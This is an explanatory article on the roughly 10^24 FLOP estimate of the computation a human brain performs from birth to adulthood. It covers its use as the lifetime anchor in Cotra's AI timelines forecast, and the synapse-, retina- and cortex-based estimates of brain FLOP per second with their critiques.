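# The 10^24 FLOP estimate of human lifetime brain computation

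## The calculation and what it is meant to measure

The human lifetime computation estimate is a rough figure of about 10^24 arithmetic operations for the computing a human brain does between birth and full adult ability. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) multiplied two round numbers, 10^15 operations per second and a billion seconds, to get this figure. Cotra was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when very powerful AI might arrive, and the figure was one of six biological reference points in the draft report. The reasoning is that a finite amount of brain activity during childhood and youth is enough to produce a competent adult, so perhaps a similar amount of computation would be enough to train a machine.

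### Units and terms

Computers store many numbers in floating point form, as digits multiplied by a base raised to some power, like scientific notation. One floating point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. FLOP measures an amount of work, as kilometres measure distance, while FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures speed. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) gives speeds of about 10^14 FLOP/s for the V100, a chip that cost around $10,000, and about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s for Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost around a billion dollars. Fugaku is about 4,000 times faster, or between three and four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Forecasters in this area use orders of magnitude because their uncertainty is usually that large.

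An AI model needs computation both for training and for running. In training, developers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, over a great many examples. Running the model means using it afterwards. Training compute is the total FLOP used in training, and it can be far larger than the compute for a single use. In Carlsmith's example, the image-recognition program ResNet-152 takes about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. Training takes so much compute because it involves running the model over and over. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, for example, trained on about five million games.

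Cotra wanted to forecast transformative AI (TAI). In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, she defined it as software with as much impact on the world as the agricultural or industrial revolution. To make this measurable, she required economic growth ten times faster than today's, so that the world economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25. This definition doesn't specify how the software works, so for the forecast she used a more concrete target, a single trained model that would have this effect if people ran many copies of it. She thought such a model could be somewhat less capable overall than a human.

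### The multiplication

Cotra supposes that an intelligent human takes about a billion seconds to go from infancy to peak productivity. If the brain works at 10^15 FLOP/s throughout, then

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP.

The units and the conversion to years are both correct. The seconds cancel, leaving a count of operations. A year of 365.25 days has 3.156 × 10^7 seconds, so a billion seconds is 31.7 years, which Cotra rounds to 32. She notes that counting from conception, when the genetic code begins to direct the building of a brain, would make no material difference. The extra nine months would add about 2.4 percent to the total.

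The billion seconds cover all the time from birth to age 32, including sleep. At 16 waking hours a day, a person has been awake for a billion seconds only after 1.5 billion calendar seconds, at about age 47 and a half. Counting only waking hours up to age 32 reduces the time to about 670 million seconds and the product to 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

The other factor, 10^15 FLOP/s, comes mainly from counting synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and how often they fire. Carlsmith, whose investigation Cotra drew on, asks how fast a computer would have to be to perform tasks as well as a brain. He judges it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, which "may be very hard to create", and all the memory and internal bandwidth the computer can use. He does not assume that the brain does floating point arithmetic or anything like it. The statement that a brain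 performs 10^24 FLOP while growing up is therefore shorthand for the claim that a computer with the right program would perform about 10^24 FLOP in keeping pace with a person for 32 years. A better program might need fewer, because Carlsmith does not claim that 10^15 FLOP/s is the minimum speed.

10^24 FLOP is about ten times the compute used in the largest training run of 2019, which produced AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II. By 2022, Google had trained its language model PaLM with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, according to the research group Epoch AI.

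### Brain rate, brain total and training requirement

Much of the confusion about the estimate comes from running together three quantities, two of which even share a unit.

| Quantity | Unit | Standard value | What it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain rate | FLOP/s | 10^15 | How fast must a computer be to keep up with a brain? |
| Brain total | FLOP | 10^24 | How much computation does a brain do while its owner grows up? |
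| Training requirement | FLOP | about 10^27 | How much would it take to train a transformative model, if human learning is the right guide? |

The brain total is the brain rate multiplied by development time. The training requirement is the brain total multiplied by an adjustment factor. Cotra set the factor's median at about 1,000, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, mostly because today's models learn from far more data than a person does. The lifetime anchor is the hypothesis that training compute can be estimated this way. Cotra offered it as one of several hypotheses, said she was quite sceptical of it, and gave it 5 percent of the weight in her forecast.

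One Nvidia H100 chip runs at roughly the brain rate, according to the post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, though it draws 700 watts and the brain draws 20. In that sense, a machine that matches the brain's speed fits on a desk. Running at full speed, the same chip would need 32 years to perform the brain total. A thousand of them, if they could share the work perfectly, would need a million seconds, or 11.6 days. The same thousand chips would take 32 years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

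Published summaries do not always distinguish the brain total from the adjusted figures. Epoch AI's guide describes the lifetime anchor as the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32, but gives about 10^27 FLOP for it and, a few lines later, a median of about 10^28. Both figures already include the adjustment, so neither is the brain total. The higher one is the median of Cotra's whole probability distribution. Her report also contains another rate, about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, which is her central guess for the computation needed to run a transformative model. Other anchors use that rate, but the lifetime anchor makes no direct assumption about the size of the finished model.

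### Subjective seconds

Models can process data at a different speed from people, so Cotra measures their experience in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. People read about three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. In an example of Cotra's that Epoch AI quotes, a model runs on 1,000 times as many FLOP/s as a brain but also processes 3,000 to 4,000 words a second, so it does about as much computation per subjective second as a brain does per second.

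Speeding up a simulated childhood saves no computation. Suppose a computer simulates a growing brain at ten times normal speed. It has to run at 10^16 FLOP/s instead of 10^15, but it gets through a billion subjective seconds in 100 million real ones, a little over three years. The total is still 10^24 FLOP.

Subjective seconds also allow a comparison between a model's training and a person's learning. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Cotra estimates that at human reading speed this is about 100 billion subjective seconds, or 100 lifetimes of a billion seconds each, spent reading without sleep or breaks. At 16 hours of reading a day, the same text would take about 150 lifetimes.

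A billion subjective seconds turns up elsewhere in the report with quite another meaning. For the anchors that rest on the behaviour of existing neural networks, Cotra computes training compute as

FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points.

The middle term is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a change improved it. In a summary posted under Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines*, Rohin Shah explains that it might be as short as one subjective second for tasks like predicting text, or as long as a billion seconds (about 32 years) for tasks like doing good scientific research. He puts the number of data points for a model of median size at about 10^13. At the long extreme, each of those data points would therefore require as much experience as the lifetime anchor assumes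 for the whole of training.

### Earlier calculations

The habit of taking something the brain does every second and multiplying it by the seconds in a life is much older than the 2020 report. John von Neumann (1958), in *The Computer & the Brain*, used it to guess how much memory the nervous system needs. He allowed each nerve cell 14 bits of input a second (a bit is one binary digit), assumed 10^10 cells, and took a normal life to be 60 years, or about 2 × 10^9 seconds. If the brain never truly forgets anything, for which he thought there was some evidence, its memory must hold

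14 × 10^10 bits/s × 2 × 10^9 s = 2.8 × 10^20 bits.

He uses calendar seconds too. His result is an amount of storage, so it is not direct evidence about a count of operations, but his calculation has the same form as Cotra's.

Von Neumann's estimate had the same weak point, its per-second rate. In a 2012 foreword to von Neumann's book, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil objected that 14 inputs a second is too low by at least three orders of magnitude, and separately that people keep only a very small fraction of what they experience. The first objection would raise the estimate and the second would lower it. Ralph Merkle's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988) reported a much smaller figure from the psychologist Thomas Landauer. Landauer reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music and were later tested on the material, and found that they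 retained very nearly two bits per second whatever the material was. Over a lifetime that makes somewhat more than 10^9 bits. Von Neumann's and Landauer's results differ by about eleven orders of magnitude, almost entirely because they chose to count different things per second.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural network research, made a related comparison in a conversation on AIhub. He treated each eye fixation, a moment when the eyes rest on one point, as a training example. A person makes perhaps ten billion fixations in a life and has about 100 trillion synapses, or at least 10,000 synapses per example. Hinton then trained an artificial network with a similar ratio of parameters to examples on 60,000 images and found that it learned well. He was interested in how much data a brain gets for its size and did not count operations.

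The best-known forecasts from brain computation did not use the length of a human lifetime. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec estimated that matching human behaviour would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 computer instructions per second. He extended the trend in computer prices and predicted that such a machine would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. Kurzweil used the same method with 10^16 calculations per second in the *Singularity is Near Appendix* (2005) and arrived at about 2023. Both compared the brain's computing speed with the speed of hardware at a given price, so their dates do not depend on how long humans take to mature.

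Both men thought that hardware alone would not be enough. In a conversation published as Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil called the availability of the software the more controversial question. Moravec described training as a separate computation. He imagined supercomputers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer inside a robot, that would work through large training sets and pass the results on to every robot sold. But he did not include that computation in his forecast. Cotra set out to correct this omission. She told Filan that the older forecasts came out too early because the forecasters underestimated how hard it is to find the right program once one has a computer fast enough to run it.

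The lifetime anchor estimates the computation needed for that search as the amount a brain performs during one human upbringing, plus an allowance for less efficient methods. Cotra's evolution anchor instead counts the computation performed by every nervous system since the first neurons, about 10^41 FLOP, 17 orders of magnitude more than the 10^24 FLOP brain estimate. She gave most of the weight to the neural network anchors, whose medians range from roughly 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.

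## Brain FLOP per second estimated from synapses and spikes

Carlsmith bases his figure of 10^15 FLOP/s mainly on the "mechanistic method", which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's working parts.

A neuron receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends signals along one long fibre called an axon. When the voltage across the cell's membrane passes a threshold, the cell fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down the axon to synapses on other cells. At each synapse, the spike can release chemicals that push the next cell's voltage up or down. Learning changes the size of that push, which is called the synapse's weight.

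A great deal of other chemistry goes on inside the cell, and Carlsmith leaves most of it out. His reason is that a process inside a cell can affect a task only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that gets those signals right can skip the rest. His budget has four parts, each in FLOP/s:

brain rate = synaptic transmission + firing decisions + learning + other signalling.

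Synaptic transmission is the computation needed to represent spikes as they arrive at synapses. The FLOP per second it requires is the number of synapses, times the spikes reaching each one per second, times the FLOP needed per spike. A firing decision is the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, given the inputs it has received.

### The number of synapses

Synapses are 200 to 500 nanometres across, so they are visible only under an electron microscope, and they start to decay soon after death. Researchers count them in small tissue samples and scale up. Most published figures are between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses per neuron. The best count of neurons is 86 billion. Carlsmith rounds this to 100 billion, which gives 10^14 to 10^15 synapses for the whole brain.

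The top of that range looks high. The cerebral cortex has only 10 to 20 billion neurons, so even at 10,000 synapses each it would have 1 to 2 × 10^14. About 69 billion of the remaining neurons are in the cerebellum, where the most common cells have comparatively few synapses. AI Impacts, a research group whose figures Carlsmith cites, put the brain's total at 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14. Carlsmith still allows that the true number could exceed 10^15, because neuroscientists have been badly wrong about basic facts of the brain before. They long accepted that it has ten glial cells (the other main type of brain cell) for every neuron, but the ratio is about one to one.

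### How often neurons fire

Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings in living animals mostly show averages between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second. These averages are probably too high, because electrodes detect active cells more easily than quiet ones. By one estimate, more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings may miss them.

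Peter Lennie (2003) avoided this bias by estimating firing rates from energy use. After a spike, a neuron uses energy to pump sodium and potassium ions back across its membrane, so the brain's energy supply limits how often its neurons can fire on average. Lennie estimated that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 spikes per second. When he chose every assumption to lower the energy needed per spike, his estimate rose only to 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

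AI Impacts estimated 0.1 to 2 spikes per second from several kinds of evidence. Carlsmith gives most weight to the energy argument and uses 0.1 to 1, while the experts he interviewed tended to use 1 to 10. An average of 10 spikes per second would raise the top of his range tenfold, but it would also mean that Lennie's estimate is too low by one or two orders of magnitude.

The modern estimate differs from older ones most in the rate it assumes for each connection. In 1999 Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second and got 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. At 0.1 to 1 spike per second, the same connections would handle only 10^13 to 10^14 spikes per second.

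Multiplying Carlsmith's two ranges gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses every second. The extremes may not occur together, because a brain with the most synapses per neuron might not have the energy for its neurons to fire at the highest rate. All these synapse counts and firing rates date from 2020 or earlier, but each range spans a factor of ten, so a newer measurement would have to fall well outside its range to change the estimate much.

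### FLOP per spike

The simplest estimate is one FLOP for each spike that arrives at a synapse. A spike either arrives or it doesn't, so a computer only has to add the synapse's weight to the receiving cell's voltage, without multiplying. The addition can also use fewer bits than the 32 in a standard FLOP. Estimates of the precision of synaptic strength range from about one bit to about five, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough.

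Real synapses are unreliable, and some release their chemicals on fewer than a tenth of the spikes that reach them. Carlsmith thinks a computer could imitate this randomness with little computation, though Erik De Schutter, one of the neuroscientists he consulted, considered it an open question whether the brain manipulates the randomness in more complicated ways. The effect of a spike also rises and fades over some milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP per spike for this alone. Carlsmith's high figure is 100 FLOP per spike, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves a margin.

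These estimates assume that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would need 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, which even at one FLOP each equals or exceeds the top of Carlsmith's range. He admits that his estimate depends heavily on this assumption. Counting by spikes seems reasonable for transmission, since a synapse transmits little between spikes, but it is less secure for learning, since a synapse's internal chemistry may keep changing between them.

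### Firing decisions, learning and the rest

Simulating neurons' firing decisions may take roughly as much compute as simulating synapses' responses to spikes. The brain has thousands of times more synapses than neurons, but a synapse receives a spike perhaps once a second or less, while a simulated neuron may have to check whether to fire a thousand times a second.

The computation required then depends on the neuron model. The least demanding model Carlsmith considers is the rule used in many artificial neural networks, which outputs the sum of the inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. At one FLOP every 10 milliseconds, this takes 100 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^13 FLOP/s for the brain. A model by Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many firing patterns seen in real cells, takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of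 equations for the currents through a cell's membrane, takes 120 FLOP every tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith regards this model as more than the task requires and uses it as his high case.

A program might not need to check so often. Sarpeshkar appears to count the 1,200 FLOP needed to run the Hodgkin-Huxley model for a millisecond only when a neuron fires. For 100 billion neurons firing 0.1 to 1 times a second, this comes to between 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s, a thousand to ten thousand times less than solving the same equations for every millisecond.

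Nobody knows how the brain learns, so the allowance for learning is based on comparison with known methods. Hebbian rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the cells on either side, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the method behind modern AI, adjusts each weight according to how it contributed to an error, and roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. Several experts told Carlsmith they found 1 to 100 FLOP per arriving spike plausible. He also notes that many of the changes involved in learning are slow and rare. In one study of adult mice, only 3 to 5 percent of the small protrusions that carry synapses appeared or disappeared over two weeks.

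More recent work supports the comparison with gradient descent. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (Petrovici, 2026) reviews models in which separate compartments of a neuron's dendrites carry different information. A synapse could then calculate an error signal from local information and learn by gradient descent in real time. If such signals mattered only when spikes arrived, a factor of about two would still be a fair guess. If a computer had to update every compartment continuously, the FLOP estimate would rise towards the figures for updating at every time step. The paper gives no FLOP count that would decide between the two.

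Carlsmith adds no FLOP per second for the brain's other signals. Neuropeptides, relatively large molecules that drift between cells, act slowly and affect whole groups of neurons, and a nerve ending may fire about 400 times before it releases one packet of them. Glial cells do some signalling, but a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron. He is less sure about leaving out electrical synapses, which are direct channels between cells. They are rarer than chemical synapses but may need an update at every time step.

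### Three cases worked through

Carlsmith gives low and high figures for each part of the estimate, and a middle figure for some, but he doesn't calculate a central case. The central case below uses the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale and Izhikevich's neuron model.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
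| Arriving spikes per second | 10^13 | about 10^14 | 10^15 |
| FLOP per spike for transmission | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Transmission, FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^15 | 10^17 |
| FLOP/s per neuron for firing decisions | 100 | 13,000 | 1.2 million |
| Firing decisions for 10^11 neurons, FLOP/s | 10^13 | 1.3 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^17 |
| FLOP per spike for learning | under 1 | 3 | 100 |
| Learning, FLOP/s | under 10^13 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^17 |
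| Total, FLOP/s | 2 to 3 × 10^13 | 2.6 × 10^15 | 3.2 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith rounds the ends of the range to 10^13 and 10^17 because he thinks adding up such rough numbers would suggest more precision than they have. The central estimate is 2.6 times the standard 10^15, which is close agreement for an estimate of this kind. Half of the central total comes from firing decisions, so the popular summary "synapses times firing rate" omits the largest term.

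The low and high estimates in the transmission row differ by four orders of magnitude. The synapse count accounts for one, the firing rate for another, and the FLOP per spike for two. Better measurement could narrow the ranges for synapse count and firing rate. The FLOP per spike depends on how much detail a model can leave out and still perform the brain's tasks, which can't be determined by counting more cells.

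These totals are meant to estimate how much computation would be enough, not the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs when the only example is a steel bridge. Calculating how many bricks could replace the steel gives a sufficient number, but a better design might use far fewer.

His own example with a computer chip suggests how large the gap could be. The V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 clock cycles per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10^14, which is 200,000 times less. This ratio doesn't carry over to the brain, because neurons aren't transistors, but it shows that counting small parts can greatly overstate how much a machine computes. Such a count can also give too low an answer if it leaves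 out something the brain depends on.

### How much of a neuron's detail matters

Dendrites pose the most serious challenge to the upper limit. The simple models add up a neuron's inputs as though they all arrived at one point, but real dendrites have voltage-sensitive channels and can produce their own spikes. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites produced five to ten times as many spikes as the cell body. Energy is scarce in the brain, so that much activity probably does something useful.

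Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) measured this complexity by training artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex, as it received random synaptic inputs. According to *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025), the networks needed five to eight hidden layers (the layers between input and output) to imitate the cell successfully. When the researchers removed the effects of NMDA receptors, which amplify certain combinations of inputs, one hidden layer was enough.

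Carlsmith calculated the compute needed to run a seven-layer version of the network from a 2020 draft of the study. For every millisecond of the neuron's activity, the first layer needs about 5.7 million steps, each a multiplication and an addition, and the other six layers together need 3.4 million. That is roughly 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons, or 20,000 times the top of his range. The simulation that the network imitates would require even more compute, perhaps 10^24 FLOP/s for a whole brain.

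Carlsmith has good reasons for not raising his range to cover this. The researchers said that a smaller network might do as well, so theirs sets an upper bound. They also required it to predict both the exact voltage and the timing of spikes to the millisecond, and the brain may not depend on either so precisely. And a system that takes a lot of computation to predict need not be doing much useful computing itself. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which can't perform a supercomputer's tasks even though forecasting it requires one.

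Simpler models of dendrites have also done fairly well. In 2003 Poirazi and colleagues used a two-layer network to predict the output of a detailed model of a pyramidal cell. It accounted for 94 percent of the variation, compared with 82 percent for a single layer. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, gave a reason why modeling dendrites this way may add little computation. If a neuron adds 1,000 inputs, at one FLOP each, and then applies one non-linear operation, at 10 FLOP, the total is 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are split among ten dendritic branches, each with its own non-linear operation, the total rises only to 1,120. Because dendrites branch like trees, the number of these operations can't exceed the number of inputs, which limits the increase to about elevenfold.

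That limit holds only if the computer already processes every input at every time step. Carlsmith's estimate counts operations only when spikes arrive. If each branch needed updating every millisecond whether or not spikes arrived, 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron could multiply the estimate by a similar factor. The tree argument therefore supports his upper limit less strongly than it first appears to.

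Newer evidence from living animals favours simple models. Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, used recordings of large groups of neurons to predict each cell's activity from that of the others. His model gives each input a weight, adds the weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability of firing. The inputs don't interact, so the model is equivalent to a standard artificial neuron. In a recording of 1,485 cells in a mouse's hippocampus, a region important for memory, the model needed 214 inputs for the typical neuron and explained over 90 percent of the variability in its activity. In the mouse visual cortex, it needed 108 inputs and explained 91 percent.

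The hippocampus data came in steps of 0.03 seconds, or about 33 per second. Adding 214 inputs at each step would take roughly 7,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or 7 × 10^14 FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. This rough estimate extrapolates a long way from a result in mice, but it falls near the middle of Carlsmith's range.

Lynn and Beniaguev's team asked different questions, so their results can both be right. Lynn's time steps are too coarse to test whether the brain uses millisecond timing, and his model predicts a cell's activity from that of its neighbours without tracing the synapses between them. The model also performed worst in the roundworm *C. elegans*, explaining 62 percent of the variability, even though the researchers could record the worm's entire brain and so had nearly all of each cell's inputs.

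Specialists still disagree about how well simple artificial neurons describe real ones. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* calls them "dramatic oversimplifications", while Lynn concludes that they describe most neurons. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (2026) cites Beniaguev's result and still treats neurons as simple on-off units for some purposes, on the grounds that the brain relies on large populations of them.

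This recent work doesn't change either end of the range, because the low end already assumes neurons about as simple as Lynn's and the high end already leaves out Beniaguev's. Lynn's work does give a reason to put somewhat more weight on the lower half.

### The case for 10^14 or less

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has argued that 10^14 FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound for running an AI as capable as a human. He starts from Carlsmith's figures and takes the lower option at each step. He prefers 10^14 synapses to 10^15 because he traces the larger number to an unexplained figure in a talk and several roundings in the same direction. He also thinks an average of 0.1 spikes per second is closer to the truth than 1. This gives 10^13 to 10^14 spikes arriving at synapses each second, and he allows one FLOP for each. In one model of dendrites that he finds plausible, groups of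 neighbouring synapses perform little more than the logical operations AND and OR, which would take less than one FLOP per spike.

Byrnes then divides his estimate by perhaps another 100, because programmers who understood the brain's methods could code them directly instead of simulating neurons. For instance, multiplying two numbers on a laptop takes far less computation than simulating the circuits of a pocket calculator as it multiplies them. He acknowledges that he gives no justification for the size of this factor.

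Byrnes's figures for synapses and firing rates are well supported. But he leaves out the computation needed to decide when each neuron fires, which would take 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP per second with Izhikevich's model. His bound therefore holds only if a rule that takes much less computation is enough, or if direct programming reduces the computation by a large factor. The V100 example makes such a reduction plausible but doesn't show how large it would be. If Byrnes is right, the lifetime total falls from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP or below.

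David Dalrymple, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, disagrees with Byrnes by three orders of magnitude. He allows about 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, guessing that each small compartment of a neuron contains about ten interacting quantities that change about 100 times a second. With 10^14 synapses, that gives 10^17 FLOP/s. Dalrymple accepts that his figure would be much lower for a brain only using what it already knew. Slow chemical processes can't affect a thought that is over in a second, but they can affect what the brain learns from it. His objection therefore applies more to the brain total, which is meant to measure learning, than to Byrnes's claim about running a machine that has finished learning.

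Byrnes compares his bound with an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Another objection is that the card reaches that speed only when it multiplies full tables of numbers, in which zeros take as much computation as any other number. Brain activity is mostly zeros. At least nine in ten of the possible local connections in the cortex don't exist, so a full table would need 10^15 entries to represent 10^14 synapses. Updating it 100 times a second would take 10^17 FLOP/s.

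Memory bandwidth may be an even tighter limit. If the card has to fetch about one byte for every FLOP, 10^14 FLOP/s requires 10^14 bytes a second. An RTX 4090 can move only 10^12, so a single brain model would need about 100 cards. Byrnes replies that an adult brain probably stores 10 gigabytes of information or less, which one card could read 100 times a second. That works only if a program can compute with the compressed information directly. The brain may use so many synapses because spreading information out makes it quicker to use.

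On ordinary graphics cards, a faithful copy of the brain's sparse activity could take 1,000 times as many FLOP as there are spikes. Carlsmith's estimate leaves out such hardware limits. Some chip designers, such as Cerebras, are trying to build hardware that skips the zeros in sparse computations.

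## Brain FLOP per second estimated from machines and physical limits

Carlsmith's count of synapses and spikes puts the brain's rate between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. The range is wide largely because nobody knows how much of a neuron's detail a model needs. Carlsmith names three other methods that avoid this question. Researchers can measure how much computation a computer uses for a task that part of the brain also does (the functional method), calculate the most computation that physics allows on the brain's energy supply (the limit method), or compare the signal traffic in brains and computers (the communication method).

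### Scaling up from the retina

The functional method needs a piece of the brain whose job a machine can already do. The estimate is then

whole-brain FLOP/s = machine's FLOP/s ÷ share of the brain doing the same job.

The retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, is a natural candidate because neuroscientists understand it better than almost any other neural circuit. Moravec's figure of 10^14 instructions per second came from it. He treated the retina as doing two things, detecting edges and detecting motion, and his work on robot vision suggested that a computer needs about 100 calculations for each detection. About a million ganglion cells carry the retina's output to the brain. Moravec allowed each of them ten detections a second, because people can't tell separate images apart much faster than that:

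10^6 cells × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second.

He took the brain to be about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina, rounded this to 100,000 and arrived at 10^14.

The estimate depends heavily on which measure is used to scale from the retina to the brain. Sarpeshkar puts the retina's weight at 0.4 grams, compared with Moravec's 0.02, which reduces the ratio of brain weight to retina weight to about 4,000. Scaling by energy use also gives about 4,000. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Applied to Moravec's 10^9 for the retina, these ratios give estimates from 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain.

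Moravec also left out much of what the retina does, such as compensating for the movement of objects, signaling when an expected flash fails to appear, adapting to enormous changes in brightness and suppressing vision while the eyes jump. Carlsmith therefore looked at artificial networks that predict the spikes of real ganglion cells. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained one on the responses of salamander cells to natural scenes. Its predictions correlated with the recordings at more than 0.7, and the cells' own reliability was only 0.8.

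This network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP to predict one second of one cell's output. Most of the computation is in the first layer, so extra cells add little. Predicting 2,500 cells takes 2.24 × 10^10 FLOP per second of output, or about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, which gives 10^13 FLOP/s for a retina with a million such cells. But a typical experiment covered 5 to 15 cells, at roughly 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s each. The result therefore varies by a factor of about 200 depending on how many cells share a network, and Carlsmith says he has no clear way to choose that number. A network for primate cells by Batty and colleagues (2017) gives about 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina. Scaling the estimates from the two networks up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

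Before any scaling, the networks need 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as Moravec allowed for the same tissue. Carlsmith finds it surprising that the functions Moravec left out would need so much computation. A more likely explanation for much of the gap is that Moravec estimated the computation needed to produce useful output, while the networks reproduce individual spike trains, in Batty's case in steps of 0.83 milliseconds.

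The retina may also be a poor sample of the brain. It has fewer connections than the cortex, and signals mostly pass through it in one direction. Moravec thought it might do more computation per gram than the brain does on average, since vision matters so much to survival. The most serious difference for the lifetime estimate is that the retina probably changes less with experience.

### A worked case from the visual cortex

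The visual cortex is harder to understand than the retina, but machines can perform a task that resembles part of what it does. Neural networks that sort photographs into categories develop detectors for lines and curves similar to those in the visual cortex. One such network explained about half of the predictable variation in the firing of neurons in monkeys' primary visual cortex, or V1.

Carlsmith starts with EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network. Its top five labels include the correct one 95 percent of the time, which is roughly human accuracy on the same test. The network uses 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, and running the network at that rate takes 10^10 FLOP/s.

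He then has to guess two numbers. One is the share of the brain that does this job. The visual cortex holds perhaps 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons, and his middle case supposes that 1 percent of its capacity goes to classifying images, or 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain. The other is an allowance for what people still do better. He uses a factor of 100, about the extra computation needed to run BiT-L, a larger model that copes better with unfamiliar photographs. The result is

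10^10 FLOP/s × 100 ÷ 0.001 = 10^15 FLOP/s

with the larger share, and 10^16 with the smaller. A low case, with 10 percent of the visual cortex and an allowance of 10, gives 10^13 to 10^14. A high case, with 1 percent of V1 alone and an allowance of 1,000, gives 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17.

Neither guess is based on a measurement. In mice, the neurons in V1 that respond to pictures also respond to the animal's own movements. When researchers recorded 307 V1 neurons in monkeys, the picture accounted for more than 15 percent of the variation in firing in only about half of them. It may not make sense to ask what share of such tissue does image classification, a question Carlsmith compares to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

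The allowance for human ability is no more certain. The standard test has 1,000 categories, while people can plausibly recognise more than 10,000, including particular mugs and chairs. The performance of several recognition systems fell by 40 to 45 percent on ObjectNet, a set of more varied real-world photographs. The estimate also depends on the choice of task. EfficientDet-D7, which locates every object in a picture instead of giving the picture one label, takes 300 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. Replacing EfficientNet-B2 with it and changing nothing else would raise the middle case to between 3 × 10^17 and 3 × 10^18, although locating objects presumably occupies more of the cortex too.

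Carlsmith takes the exercise as weak evidence that 10^17 FLOP/s is not far too low. A much higher estimate would require assuming that a network using 1,000 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2 would still do only about 1 percent of what V1 does.

### Drexler's argument for less than 10^15

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used the same kind of comparison in 2018 to argue for a lower figure. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, he concluded that a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's "basic functional capacity".

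Drexler estimated the brain's FLOP/s by taking the computation an AI system needs for a task and dividing it by the share of the brain's activity he guessed the equivalent task takes up. Baidu's Deep Speech 2 transcribed speech at close to human accuracy on about 10^9 FLOP/s. Drexler guessed a share of 0.1 percent for this task, which gives 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. An image-recognition network processing ten pictures a second needed about 10^10 FLOP/s, and a guessed share of 0.1 percent gives 10^13. Google's translation system needed about 10^11 FLOP/s to translate one sentence a second, and a guessed share of 1 percent also gives 10^13.

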